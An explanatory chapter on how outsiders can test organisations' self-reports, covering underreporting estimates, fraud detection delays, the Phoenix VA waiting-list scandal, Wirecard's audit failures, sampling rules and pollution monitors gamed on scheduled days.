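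The estimate can also be too high. A journalist may skip an incident because the firm has already announced it, which makes the overlap between the two lists too small. But a firm that admits what has already leaked, and incidents so conspicuous that everybody notices them, both lower the estimate. When the second list comes from the press or the courts, it is usually safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

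A second list is better if the people compiling it choose at random where to look and don't tell the firm their choice until its reports are in. The hospital inspectors in effect did this. When staff decided in October 2008 whether to file a report, they couldn't know whose records the inspectors would later open, so they couldn't have reported those patients' injuries more carefully than others.

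Researchers have applied the two-list method to workplace injuries in the United States, where the government's annual survey draws on injury logs kept by employers. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) matched the survey's Michigan data with other records, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses that appeared in any of the records. When the researchers used capture-recapture to allow for cases that appeared in none of them, the share missed rose to as much as 68%.

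Even 68% could be too low, because a worker who fears for her job may neither tell her employer nor claim compensation, so the same injuries tend to be missing from both lists. But part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because the rules on which injuries an employer must log differ from the rules on which ones qualify for compensation.

### Checking reported amounts against measurements

Some self-reports give amounts, so there are no separate incidents to match. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, factories report how much of each listed chemical they release each year, and they may estimate the amount instead of measuring it. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the trend in reported air emissions with the concentrations measured by government monitors. Factories reported large reductions, but the measured concentrations did not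 always fall accordingly.

A mismatch like this needs careful interpretation, because most chemicals in the air also come from sources other than factories. Suppose factories account for half of a chemical in a town's air and report cutting their emissions by 60%. If nothing else changes, a true 60% cut should lower the concentration by 30%, and a fall of only 20% would mean the real cut was about 40%. But heavier traffic could produce the same reading even if the factories had told the truth. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring emissions at the factories' chimneys.

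De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The monitors' readings followed this pattern, but the amounts that factories reported for lead and nitric acid did not. People who guess or round their figures can produce odd digits as easily as people who invent them, so the test can't show whether a factory lied. But it is easy to run and requires only the reported numbers, so it is a reasonable way to choose which figures to check by measurement.

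### Why a count of incidents is hard to read

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the reporting rate. A reader who sees only the number of reports can't tell whether the number of events or the reporting rate has changed. Ten of the hospital administrators in the 2012 study had the same difficulty with their own data.

Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients one year and 80 the next. In the first year, staff report 14% of these events. In the second, the hospital persuades them to report every event of the kinds they commonly report, which the inspectors calculated would have raised the national reporting rate to 38%. At that rate, the hospital's count rises from 14 to about 30, even though it harmed a fifth fewer patients. If a regulator or newspaper punishes the hospital for the increase, its managers will learn to discourage reports.

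Low counts can be equally misleading. The US government's Care Compare website shows families choosing a nursing home how often residents fall and suffer major injuries, based on what the homes report. According to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that inspectors examined. The inspectors concluded that the low rates were probably due to missing reports rather than fewer falls.

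Some of this pattern is unavoidable. If every home had the same number of falls, the homes that reported the fewest would automatically have the lowest published rates. This is why a family shouldn't rely on the rate. If one home has ten serious falls and reports three, and another of the same size has six and reports them all, the first home will look twice as safe on the website even though it is more dangerous.

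Readers also can't correct the figures by applying the 43% to every home, because the share of falls that goes unreported varies by state and type of owner. LTCCC (2026), a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents, breaks down the study's 42,236 falls in webinar slides. Homes failed to report between 21% of falls in South Dakota and 64% in Washington, D.C., and 45% at for-profit homes compared with 33% at government ones. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed to Report Over Half of Falls* found a higher share, 55%, among agencies that care for patients at home.

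A count of zero deserves the same suspicion. If a hospital ward harms ten patients in a year and staff report each event with a probability of 14%, the chance that nobody reports anything is 0.86^10, or 22%. The true chance is probably higher, because staff on some wards rarely file reports. An annual report that lists no incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the reader knows that someone was looking and that staff usually report what they find. The same caution applies to counts of AI incidents.

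The surest way to interpret a change in the count is to repeat the independent measurement using the same definitions. If that is too expensive, outcomes that someone else records can help. If reports of medication errors double while the number of deaths coroners attribute to them stays flat, better reporting is the more likely explanation. The organisation's own reports of serious events are less helpful alone, because the hospital studies found no sign that staff were more likely to report those events.

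### What confidential reporting in aviation gains and gives up

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed them to do. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

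The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics still send NASA accounts of what went wrong through this programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone for details before they remove the names and put many of the accounts in a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

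This makes pilots more likely to meet the earlier condition for disclosing bad news. A pilot risks almost nothing by reporting, because NASA keeps the name secret, but one who stays silent will have no protection if the FAA finds out anyway. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives thousands. Air traffic has grown too, so we can't tell from the increase how far the reporting rate has risen. NASA warns users of the database that they can't infer from it how common a problem is, since nobody knows what share of events people report.

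The public gives up a good deal in return. The accounts omit the names of airlines, so passengers can't use them to avoid a careless one, and the FAA forgoes penalties it might otherwise have imposed. Organisations can also keep more secret than they need to in order to get candid reports. NASA paid for a telephone survey that asked about 24,000 pilots how often they had experienced various hazards. The survey could have supplied the rates that voluntary reports can't. When the Associated Press requested the results, NASA initially refused, partly because they might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. It released some of the data at the end of 2007, after the refusal became public.

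Confidential reporting is acceptable in aviation partly because crashes are almost impossible to hide. Investigators examine crashes separately and publish findings that name the airline, so confidentiality mostly covers smaller events that outsiders would never have heard about. In an industry where even the worst failures can stay hidden, confidential reports would still help engineers learn from mistakes, but the public would need another way to find out which companies were making them.

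## Estimating how long a decline can stay hidden

If a water company has reported nothing wrong for six months, its reservoirs may be sound, or one may have been leaking chemicals unnoticed the whole time. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs a rough idea of how long such failures usually stay hidden. The detection delay is the time between a failure starting and someone who can act on it finding out. The disclosure delay is the time between managers learning of a failure and outsiders hearing about it. If contamination starts in January, managers find it in March and customers hear in September, the detection delay is two months and the disclosure delay is six.

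### How long frauds last and who finds them

Fraud cases are a useful source of figures because investigators try to establish when each fraud began. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members described the largest fraud they had recently investigated, giving 2,402 usable answers. All the frauds were by people against the organisation they worked for, and most involved theft. The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone found it. A third were found within six months, but 5% had run for more than five years.

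Frauds by senior people lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Frauds that falsified the organisation's accounts lasted a median of 24 months. A misleading self-report is more like false accounts than a cashier's theft, so two years is a better starting guess than one for how long it can stay hidden.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and over half of the tips came from employees. External auditors were the first to detect no more than 3%. Organisations with a formal channel for tips found frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months in those without one, though organisations with a channel may also be more watchful in other ways.

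Insiders help expose fraud at large companies too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had prompted the revelations. Employees had done so in 17% of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, in 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because some probably tipped off journalists in secret.

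Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, but they have little reason to speak up. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. American law gives whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what the government recovers from frauds against it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Where there is no such reward, a lack of whistleblowers is weak evidence that there is nothing to expose.

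### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

These figures cover only detected frauds, so they understate how long frauds last. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected.

Andersen audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of America's large listed companies. When Enron's accounts fell apart in late 2001, suspicion spread to Andersen's other clients. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything the old firm had missed, and journalists and short sellers went looking for the next scandal. The researchers used this sudden scrutiny as follows:

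1. They took 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it hadn't.
2. In each group, they counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.
3. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups.
4. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.
5. If both assumptions hold, the rate at Andersen's former clients is the true rate of fraud. Dividing the rate at other companies by it gives the share of frauds that normally come out.

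For example, if frauds emerged at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies, a third of frauds would normally come out.

In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that a quarter of corporate frauds come to light. Their final estimate was a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies had a fraud under way that eventually came to light, so the true share of large companies committing fraud would be about 10% (3.4 / 0.33).

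If Andersen had tolerated more fraud than its rivals, the method would exaggerate how much stays hidden. The researchers checked eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. From 2004, when the extra scrutiny had faded, frauds emerged at similar rates among Andersen's former clients and its rivals' clients. This also suggests that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

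The assumption that every fraud at Andersen's former clients came out is almost certainly false, so the estimate understates how much fraud is hidden. If only 80% of them came out, the share that normally comes out is 26% (0.8 × 33%) rather than 33%. A bigger weakness is the small number of cases, as one of the two measures behind the final estimate rests on 21. The researchers also call these frauds "alleged", because companies usually settle such claims without admitting anything.

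### What a quiet period shows

If a hidden failure has an 8% chance of discovery each month, the mean delay before discovery is 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 months. The failure has a 92% chance of staying hidden in any one month, so the chance that it is still hidden after six months is 0.92^6, or about 61%.

Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a failure began at the water company six months ago, and has heard nothing since. The silence could have come about in two ways:

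- There is a failure and nobody has found it: 0.20 × 0.61 = 0.12.
- There is no failure: 0.80.

The chance of a hidden failure is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80), or about 13%, so six months of silence should reassure the reader only a little.

The table repeats the calculation for other discovery rates. A rate of 5.6% a month gives the 12-month median for all frauds in the ACFE survey, and 2.8% gives the 24-month median for false accounts.

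| Chance of discovery each month | Mean delay | Still hidden after 6 months | Belief after 6 quiet months (from 20%) | Belief after 24 quiet months (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 36 months | 84% | 17% | 11% |
| 5.6% | 18 months | 71% | 15% | 6% |
| 8% | 12.5 months | 61% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% | 5 months | 26% | 6% | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every month, which fits the survey fairly well. A rate of 5.6% per month implies that 29% of frauds are discovered within six months and 3% last more than five years, while ACFE found 33% and 5%. The extra cases at both ends suggest that some frauds are easy to find and others hard. A failure that stays hidden for a long time is probably one of the hard ones, so each additional quiet month provides less evidence that nothing is wrong than the one before.

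The table is also too optimistic if some failures are never discovered. Suppose that only a third ever are, which is the Andersen study's estimate for fraud, and that those have an 8% chance of discovery each month. The reader's belief then falls from 20% to 18% after six quiet months, and it can't fall below 14% however long the silence lasts.

New failures can also start during a quiet period. Suppose that each month a sound company has a 1% chance of developing a failure, and any existing failure has an 8% chance of being discovered. The estimated probability of a hidden failure then settles at about 12%, where each month without a reported incident lowers it by about 0.9 percentage points and the chance of a new failure raises it by the same amount. Ten years without a reported incident would then justify no more confidence than two or three years.

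A direct test is much more useful than waiting. If an independent laboratory runs a test that would catch four failures in five and finds nothing, the estimated probability of a hidden decline falls from 20% to about 5%. If the chance of discovering a decline were 8% a month, it would take 19 months without a discovery to lower the estimate as much.

### Why nobody notices

Managers have many motives for hiding a decline, but they also need a way to keep the published figures steady while conditions get worse. In a model by Li Jin and Stewart Myers (2006), insiders absorb bad news up to a limit. If bad news keeps coming past that limit, they give up, and everything they have hidden comes out at once.

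Suppose the water company's true profit starts at £20 million and falls by £2 million every year. The managers have £12 million of reserves that they can quietly add to reported profit. They need £2 million in the first year, £4 million in the second and £6 million in the third, so they report £20 million each time. In the fourth year the reserves are gone and they have to report £12 million. Investors see three steady years and then a 40% fall, although the decline was gradual.

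Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2009), in *Opaque financial reports, R2, and crash risk*, tested the model's prediction about share prices. They treated a company as opaque if its accounts showed signs that managers were adjusting earnings, and found that opaque companies were more prone to sudden crashes. The link seems to have faded after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American accounting rules. A crash doesn't prove that anyone was hoarding bad news. Liu (2023) notes that researchers also attribute crashes to bad news forming, in which case managers may have had nothing to hide beforehand.

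Averages can hide a decline even if nobody intends them to. If the company tests twelve reservoirs every week, it runs 624 tests a year. Suppose eleven reservoirs pass every test and the twelfth fails half of its 52. The company can truthfully report that 96% of tests were clean, and people who drink from the twelfth reservoir can't tell from that figure that anything is wrong. Separate results for each reservoir would show the problem immediately.

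Managers can also change what they measure. If the company switches from counting all complaints about its water to counting only those its own engineers have confirmed, the number will fall whether or not the water improves. A reader can ask the company to report both measures for a year. If the managers have dropped the old measure and can't say what it would show now, the reader should not treat the figures from before and after the change as a single trend.

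Staff sometimes stop seeing a problem as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986 when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because those shuttles had come back safely, people at NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

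Something similar seems to have happened at the Phoenix veterans' hospital, where many schedulers recorded the next free date as the one the patient wanted. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report on the hospital, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), describes interviews with 40 primary-care schedulers and supervisors about how they chose this date. Only 10 said they used the patient's wishes, and 10 of the other 30 said someone had taught them to use the next available date. New staff who learn the wrong method as the normal one aren't hiding anything, and they don't know there is a problem to report.

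### How the Phoenix waiting lists came to light

Managers above the hospital knew about its false dates long before the public did. In January 2012, the VA's regional office reported that Phoenix staff were recording the wrong dates and failing to put patients on the official waiting list. It recommended that the hospital's director correct both.

In 2013 the director, Sharon Helman, launched a campaign called the "Wildly Important Goal". It aimed for every primary-care doctor to have their third-next available appointment within seven days. Hospitals often measure waits by the third free slot because the first two may be open only through cancellations.

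For new patients, this measure improved from 111 days in February to 18 in May and about 12 in August. The hospital was moving to an electronic waiting list at the time, and schedulers admitted to the inspectors that they had held patients' requests without booking them. The slots these patients could have filled stayed free, so the doctors appeared to have room. About 1,200 veterans were on the waiting list in August.

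Several people raised concerns. In May 2013, the regional office found that the hospital still wasn't following the rules, and noted that the hospital's assistant chief of administration had kept its reviewers under strict oversight. That month, a senior national official waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were complying. In June, an administrative assistant asked colleagues why a veteran had waited more than 60 days when a wall chart showed an average of 36.8 days, and urged them to check the method before the director reported the figures to anyone outside.

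After telling staff in July that progress had been "extraordinary", Helman changed the goal to seeing more than 40% of new patients within 14 days of the date a scheduler created their appointment, so the time a request had spent in a drawer before then didn't count. In her self-assessment at the end of the year, she claimed large improvements. She received a pay rise and an award of $8,495, both of which the VA later took back.

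In February 2014, a doctor at the Phoenix VA hospital realised that its figures made no sense. More than 1,000 patients were on the waiting list for people who couldn't get an appointment within 90 days, yet the hospital was apparently seeing half of its new patients within 14 days. He suspected that clerks were filling only the nearest slots. When they became more efficient and started booking further ahead, the share of new patients seen within 14 days fell from 50% to 35%, so an improvement in the service made the figures worse. A month later, a doctor at another VA hospital asked how Phoenix had cut its waits, and the Phoenix doctor asked a colleague whether he could just answer "smoke and mirrors".

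The inspectors tested the official figures by searching patients' records for the earliest sign that each one had asked for care:

| Measure | Official figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new primary-care patients, 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| Primary-care appointments within 7 days of the date the patient wanted, summer 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| Veterans waiting for an appointment, April 2014 | Fewer than 300 in national data | About 1,400 on the hospital's own list and over 3,500 not on it |

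The national figure of fewer than 300 came from a data-entry fault, which technicians fixed within a day of the hospital reporting it.

Two doctors did the most to expose the gap. The VA Office of Inspector General names its principal complainants as Samuel Foote, who had retired from the hospital, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran one of its clinics. The inspectors first received the allegations through their hotline and began their review in December 2013. The review expanded after a congressional hearing in April 2014, and they published interim findings on 28 May. The medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network reports that Eric Shinseki, the head of the VA, resigned two days later.

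The public therefore learned of the false dates at Phoenix at least 28 months after regional managers did. This disclosure delay alone was longer than the median fraud in the ACFE survey. The detection delay is harder to measure because nobody has established when the practice began.

The most serious allegation, that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments, was harder to settle. Inspectors identified 40 patients who had died while on the electronic list, then reviewed the records of 3,409 patients from various sources. They found clinically significant delays in 28 cases, and six of those patients had died. But they could not conclude that poor or late care had caused the deaths, which illustrates that an insider can be right about a serious problem without being able to show how much harm it did.

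### Warning signs and false alarms

An outsider could have noticed some of the signs at Phoenix without a whistleblower, by asking for the right figures. Each also has possible innocent explanations:

- **A figure improves sharply when procedures change.** The improvement at Phoenix in spring 2013 was mostly an illusion. But an earlier fall, from 231 days to 129 in late 2012, came from managers cancelling distant appointments and offering those patients earlier ones, which is a real benefit.
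- **Two of the organisation's own figures contradict each other.** A long waiting list and short waits are hard to reconcile. Bad record-keeping can produce the same contradiction as deceit, and the Phoenix doctor who spotted it thought poor management the likelier cause.
- **Too many results are perfect.** The many zero-day waits at Phoenix are an example, although some of those patients may really have got the day they asked for.
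- **Managers dispute repeated warnings without measuring again.** When inspectors found inaccurate waiting times across the VA in 2007, officials blamed patients' preferences, but VA Office of Inspector General records show that they lacked the documents to support this. Inspectors can be wrong too, and a fresh measurement would have settled the matter.
- **Someone relaxes a check just as the results start to matter.** The waiver of 2013 fits this description, although organisations also drop checks to save time.

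Figures on how often such signs appear in bad cases are easy to misread. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one of 20 behavioural warning signs, most often living beyond their means. But the survey covered only fraud cases, so it doesn't show how many honest people have the same signs. Suppose 5% of managers are committing fraud and half of the honest ones also show at least one sign (the list includes divorce and complaints about pay). Then only 8% of the managers with a sign would be fraudsters.

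Published accounts allow a better estimate. The accounting researcher Messod Beneish developed a score that flags companies whose accounts look manipulated. A version that he and colleagues tested in 2013 flagged 71% of the most important accounting scandals, and about 18% of all companies each year between 1997 and 2005. If 10% of companies were committing fraud, as the Andersen study suggests, the score would flag 18 of every 100 companies, of which about 7 would be committing fraud and 11 would be false alarms. The share of false alarms is probably higher, because ordinary frauds are harder to spot than famous ones. It would be lower if flagging any material misstatement counted as correct, since those are more common than fraud.

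A sign that is wrong 60% of the time is still useful if it raises the chance of fraud from 10% to about 39%. That is enough to justify checking a sample of the underlying records, but not enough to justify an accusation. A second sign of the same quality would raise the chance to about 79%, but only if the two were independent, and they often aren't. At Phoenix, the short waits and the free slots both came from requests that nobody had booked, so an outsider who counted them as separate evidence would have been too confident.

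## Deciding what a check must cover

A warning sign can justify a check, but someone still has to decide which records the checker will open, and how many. If nobody decides this in advance, the managers will decide it by handing over whatever they have ready. The checker should therefore first write a specification that lists the claims to test, the evidence that would refute each one and where that evidence will come from. The specification should also set the sample, the timing and the wording of the possible conclusions.

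### Turning a report into claims that could fail

Suppose the invented water company writes, "Our rigorous testing programme covered our reservoirs, and water quality remained high all year." Hardly any evidence could refute this, because "rigorous" and "high" could mean almost anything. The checker has to replace the statement with narrower claims, and the managers should agree to these before anyone opens the records, so that they can't redefine a word after seeing the result.

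| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Source outside the company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested all twelve reservoirs every week | A week in which a reservoir had no test | The laboratory's list of samples received |
| The report includes every failed test | A failed test that isn't in the report | The laboratory's list of results |
| Lead in the water stayed below the legal limit | A sample above the limit | Samples that the checker takes |
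| Managers told the regulator about each failure within 30 days | A later notice, or none | The regulator's dated correspondence |

If the managers won't restate "rigorous" as a claim that could turn out to be false, the checker can list it as unverified.

The checker should ask who could have altered each piece of evidence before it arrived. Nobody else has handled a sample that the checker takes from the reservoir. If the laboratory emails a result to the checker, the checker relies on the laboratory's honesty. If the laboratory sends the result to the company and the company forwards a scan, the checker also relies on the company's honesty, even though the scan has the laboratory's letterhead.

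### Looking for errors and looking for omissions

Auditors look for errors by working back from the report to the evidence, for instance by picking a published test result and asking the laboratory whether it is right. To find omissions, they start from the evidence instead, picking a result from the laboratory's list and looking for it in the report.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the twelfth reservoir failed 26 of the year's 624 tests, and the company publishes only the 598 clean results. A checker who starts from the report can confirm all 598 without ever finding a failure. Drawing 59 results at random from the laboratory's full list would give the checker about a 93% chance of picking at least one of the 26 failures.

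As at Phoenix, the check can't detect what is missing from the list. If the company sent some of the twelfth reservoir's samples to a second laboratory, the first laboratory's list won't include them, but the checker can still notice that the list has fewer than 624 results.

It is much harder to confirm that an organisation has reported all its incidents than to confirm that it described ten of them correctly, because there is no expected total to compare against. A checker can search records where incidents leave traces, such as repair invoices, complaints and overtime records, and state which ones they searched.

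### Wirecard and the missing bank statements

Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for nearly a decade.

Most of Wirecard's reported profit came from card payments that three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly processed on its behalf. The partners supposedly paid much of what they owed Wirecard into accounts that a trustee managed at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. OCBC could have confirmed whether the money was there. According to a Financial Times investigation that Fortune (2020) summarises, Wirecard's auditor, EY, instead relied from 2016 to 2018 on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee.

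The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) recounts how the trustee nearly exposed the fraud in March 2016 with a statement that Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain. He then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. EY had gone back to the same source, so his second answer was no more reliable than his first. EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws.

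After press reports of invented customers, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), its staff asked for OCBC's statements for 2016 to 2018 but received none, because the trustee had reportedly ended the relationship and stopped answering enquiries. For about €1 billion of payments, they had only the trustee's own confirmations. They could match another €85 million to bank statements, but those statements came from Wirecard's banking subsidiary.

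KPMG found no discrepancy between the trustee's confirmations and Wirecard's books. The match was not evidence that the balances were correct, because Wirecard's bookkeepers had entered whatever balance the trustee confirmed each quarter. Anyone comparing two documents needs to know whether one was copied from the other.

In late 2019 the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When KPMG's investigators visited, an employee at a branch of one bank told them it was holding the balances for Wirecard. They also saw scanned letters from both banks naming Wirecard companies as the owners. They did not treat this as conclusive, and asked the departments that handle such enquiries for direct confirmation. It didn't arrive in time, and the stated reason was the pandemic.

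Some of the paperwork they did receive may have been fake. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that police found evidence that Wirecard's head of accounting forged documents in early 2020, which then went to KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

When EY asked the banks themselves, it had an answer within days. The chief executive of one bank, BPI, heard about the matter on 15 June 2020, when EY asked about the certificates. He said it was "very clear" that they were spurious, according to BusinessWorld's *Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was ‘spurious’, BPI CEO says*. Free Malaysia Today's *Wirecard crashes 40% as search for missing US$2.1 bil turns to Philippines* (2020) reports that the other bank, BDO, said the document attributed to it carried forged signatures. Wirecard was insolvent before the end of June.

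The judge in the criminal trial of three former Wirecard managers has said that EY could have exposed the affair more than a year earlier. *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (Irish Times, 2024) quotes him and, citing unnamed sources, reports that the German audit regulator found EY's work at least negligent but did not establish criminal intent. EY accepted a €500,000 penalty and a two-year ban on taking new listed clients in Germany, but disagreed with some of the findings.

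A checker who writes to a bank to confirm a company's account should find the bank's address independently, because the company may supply a false one. Before the Italian company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, its auditors tried to confirm an account by writing to an address that Parmalat had given them. Fortune reports that the address belonged to one of Parmalat's lawyers.

American auditors now work under a stricter rule, *AS 2310* (2023), from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The rule applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*, auditors must confirm cash that third parties hold, or get equally reliable evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source. They must also choose which items to confirm and keep control of the process.

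### How many records to check

Checkers can rarely examine everything, so they need to know what they can conclude from a clean sample. Suppose a share p of the records is faulty and the checker picks n records at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. If 5% of the records are faulty, the chance that 59 random picks are all clean is 0.95^59, just under 5%. A checker who finds no fault in 59 randomly picked records can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%.

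For a ceiling of 1%, the checker needs 299 clean records, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, n clean records put the ceiling at about 3/n. The number of records the checker examines matters far more than the share of the total, so 299 is enough whether the organisation has 30,000 records or 30 million.

A ceiling of 1% still allows 1,000 faults among 100,000 records. The ceiling holds only if the checker recognises every fault in the sample. If the checker notices only half, it doubles to 2%. If one of the 299 records is faulty, the ceiling rises to about 1.6%. To allow for one fault and still claim 1%, the checker needs 473 records.

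When faults are likely to cluster at one site, sampling from every site makes a check less likely to miss them. With 59 results drawn from all 624 tests, the checker had about a 7% chance of missing the failures at the twelfth reservoir. Drawing five results at random from each reservoir, 60 in all, reduces that chance to about 2.5%.

This all assumes that the checker can draw from all the records. Suppose the managers supply 90% of them and hold back the rest. The checker draws 299 from what they supplied and finds no faults, so the fault rate in the supplied records is below 1%. But every record in the missing tenth could be faulty, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or about 11%.

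| Share of records that managers supply | Highest fault rate after 59 clean records | After 299 clean records | After checking every supplied record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 99% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| 75% | 29% | 26% | 25% |

A bigger sample barely helps when managers control the supply of records. Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG had not finished analysing them, but had so far found no material mismatch with the accounts and no reason to seriously doubt that the data were authentic. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge said there had been no sign that the partner business ever existed. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, maintains that it was real and that others diverted the profits. Boursorama's *Scandale Wirecard* reports that the court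 plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

The remedy is to choose record numbers from a complete list and count any record the managers fail to produce as a fault. If the checker asks for 299 records and 30 never arrive, the fault rate could be as high as about 13%, even if the other 269 have no faults. The managers can lower that figure only by finding the missing records.

Records also go missing for innocent reasons, but it would be naive to assume that they go missing at random. American local governments run many of the monitors that show whether they meet federal air standards. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether these monitors tended to shut down when the same governments were warning residents about bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that did in 14 metropolitan areas. Those areas are a small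 part of the country, but the days missing from their records probably had some of the worst air.

### Choosing when to look

A check can also miss faults if managers know when it is coming. Many American air monitors record particle pollution only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days.

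Satellite readings of particles were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. After a month in which a county's recorded pollution exceeded the annual limit, the gap was over 7%. When pollution was far below the limit, there was no gap.

Neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle, so an innocent explanation is hard to think of. Zou also found no gap around sites that monitor every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, pollution rose on what would have been the monitored days, and the gap disappeared. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without raising them on other days to compensate.

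Local governments may have contributed to the gap. They can issue warnings that urge residents to drive less and save energy, and these were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Zou also couldn't observe individual factories, so the study doesn't establish who caused most of the gap.

A difference of a few per cent can decide whether a county meets a pollution limit. Suppose the limit is 15, the usual level is 15.5, and pollution falls by 7% on monitored days. The monitor will record about 14.4, and the county will officially comply although the true average is about 15.3.

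Announced inspections have the same weakness. They show how well an organisation performs when it is ready, which can establish whether it is able to do something at all. They also work for checking what managers can't change within the notice period, such as whether a reservoir has a backup pump. For everyday conduct, the checker should pick dates at random and keep them secret. If staff skip a safety step on one day in ten, twelve surprise visits have a 72% chance of catching them at least once (1 − 0.9^12). Twelve announced visits may never catch them, and the 3/n rule then applies only to days when staff expected a visitor.

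Checking more often also leaves less opportunity for this kind of behaviour. At sites monitored every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance, though some of the more isolated sites showed a response.

### Expense, delay and secrets

By the 3/n rule, lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% means checking about 3,000 records instead of 300. Continuous checks can be better value. According to 1993 EPA figures cited by Zou, a particle monitor cost about $21,000 a year if it ran every sixth day and $41,000 if it ran daily. Daily monitoring covered six times as many days for about twice the money, and removed the opportunity to behave differently on unmonitored days.

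Checks also take time, and managers can prolong them. KPMG worked on Wirecard for almost six months, and some of the contracts it requested took several months to arrive. Others arrived on 22 April 2020, two days before KPMG stopped accepting evidence, too late to test whether they were authentic. Wirecard had also said there were no formal minutes of certain meetings in 2016 and 2017, but EY produced some on 23 April. A specification should set a deadline for documents and treat any that arrive later as missing.

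Findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the system. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

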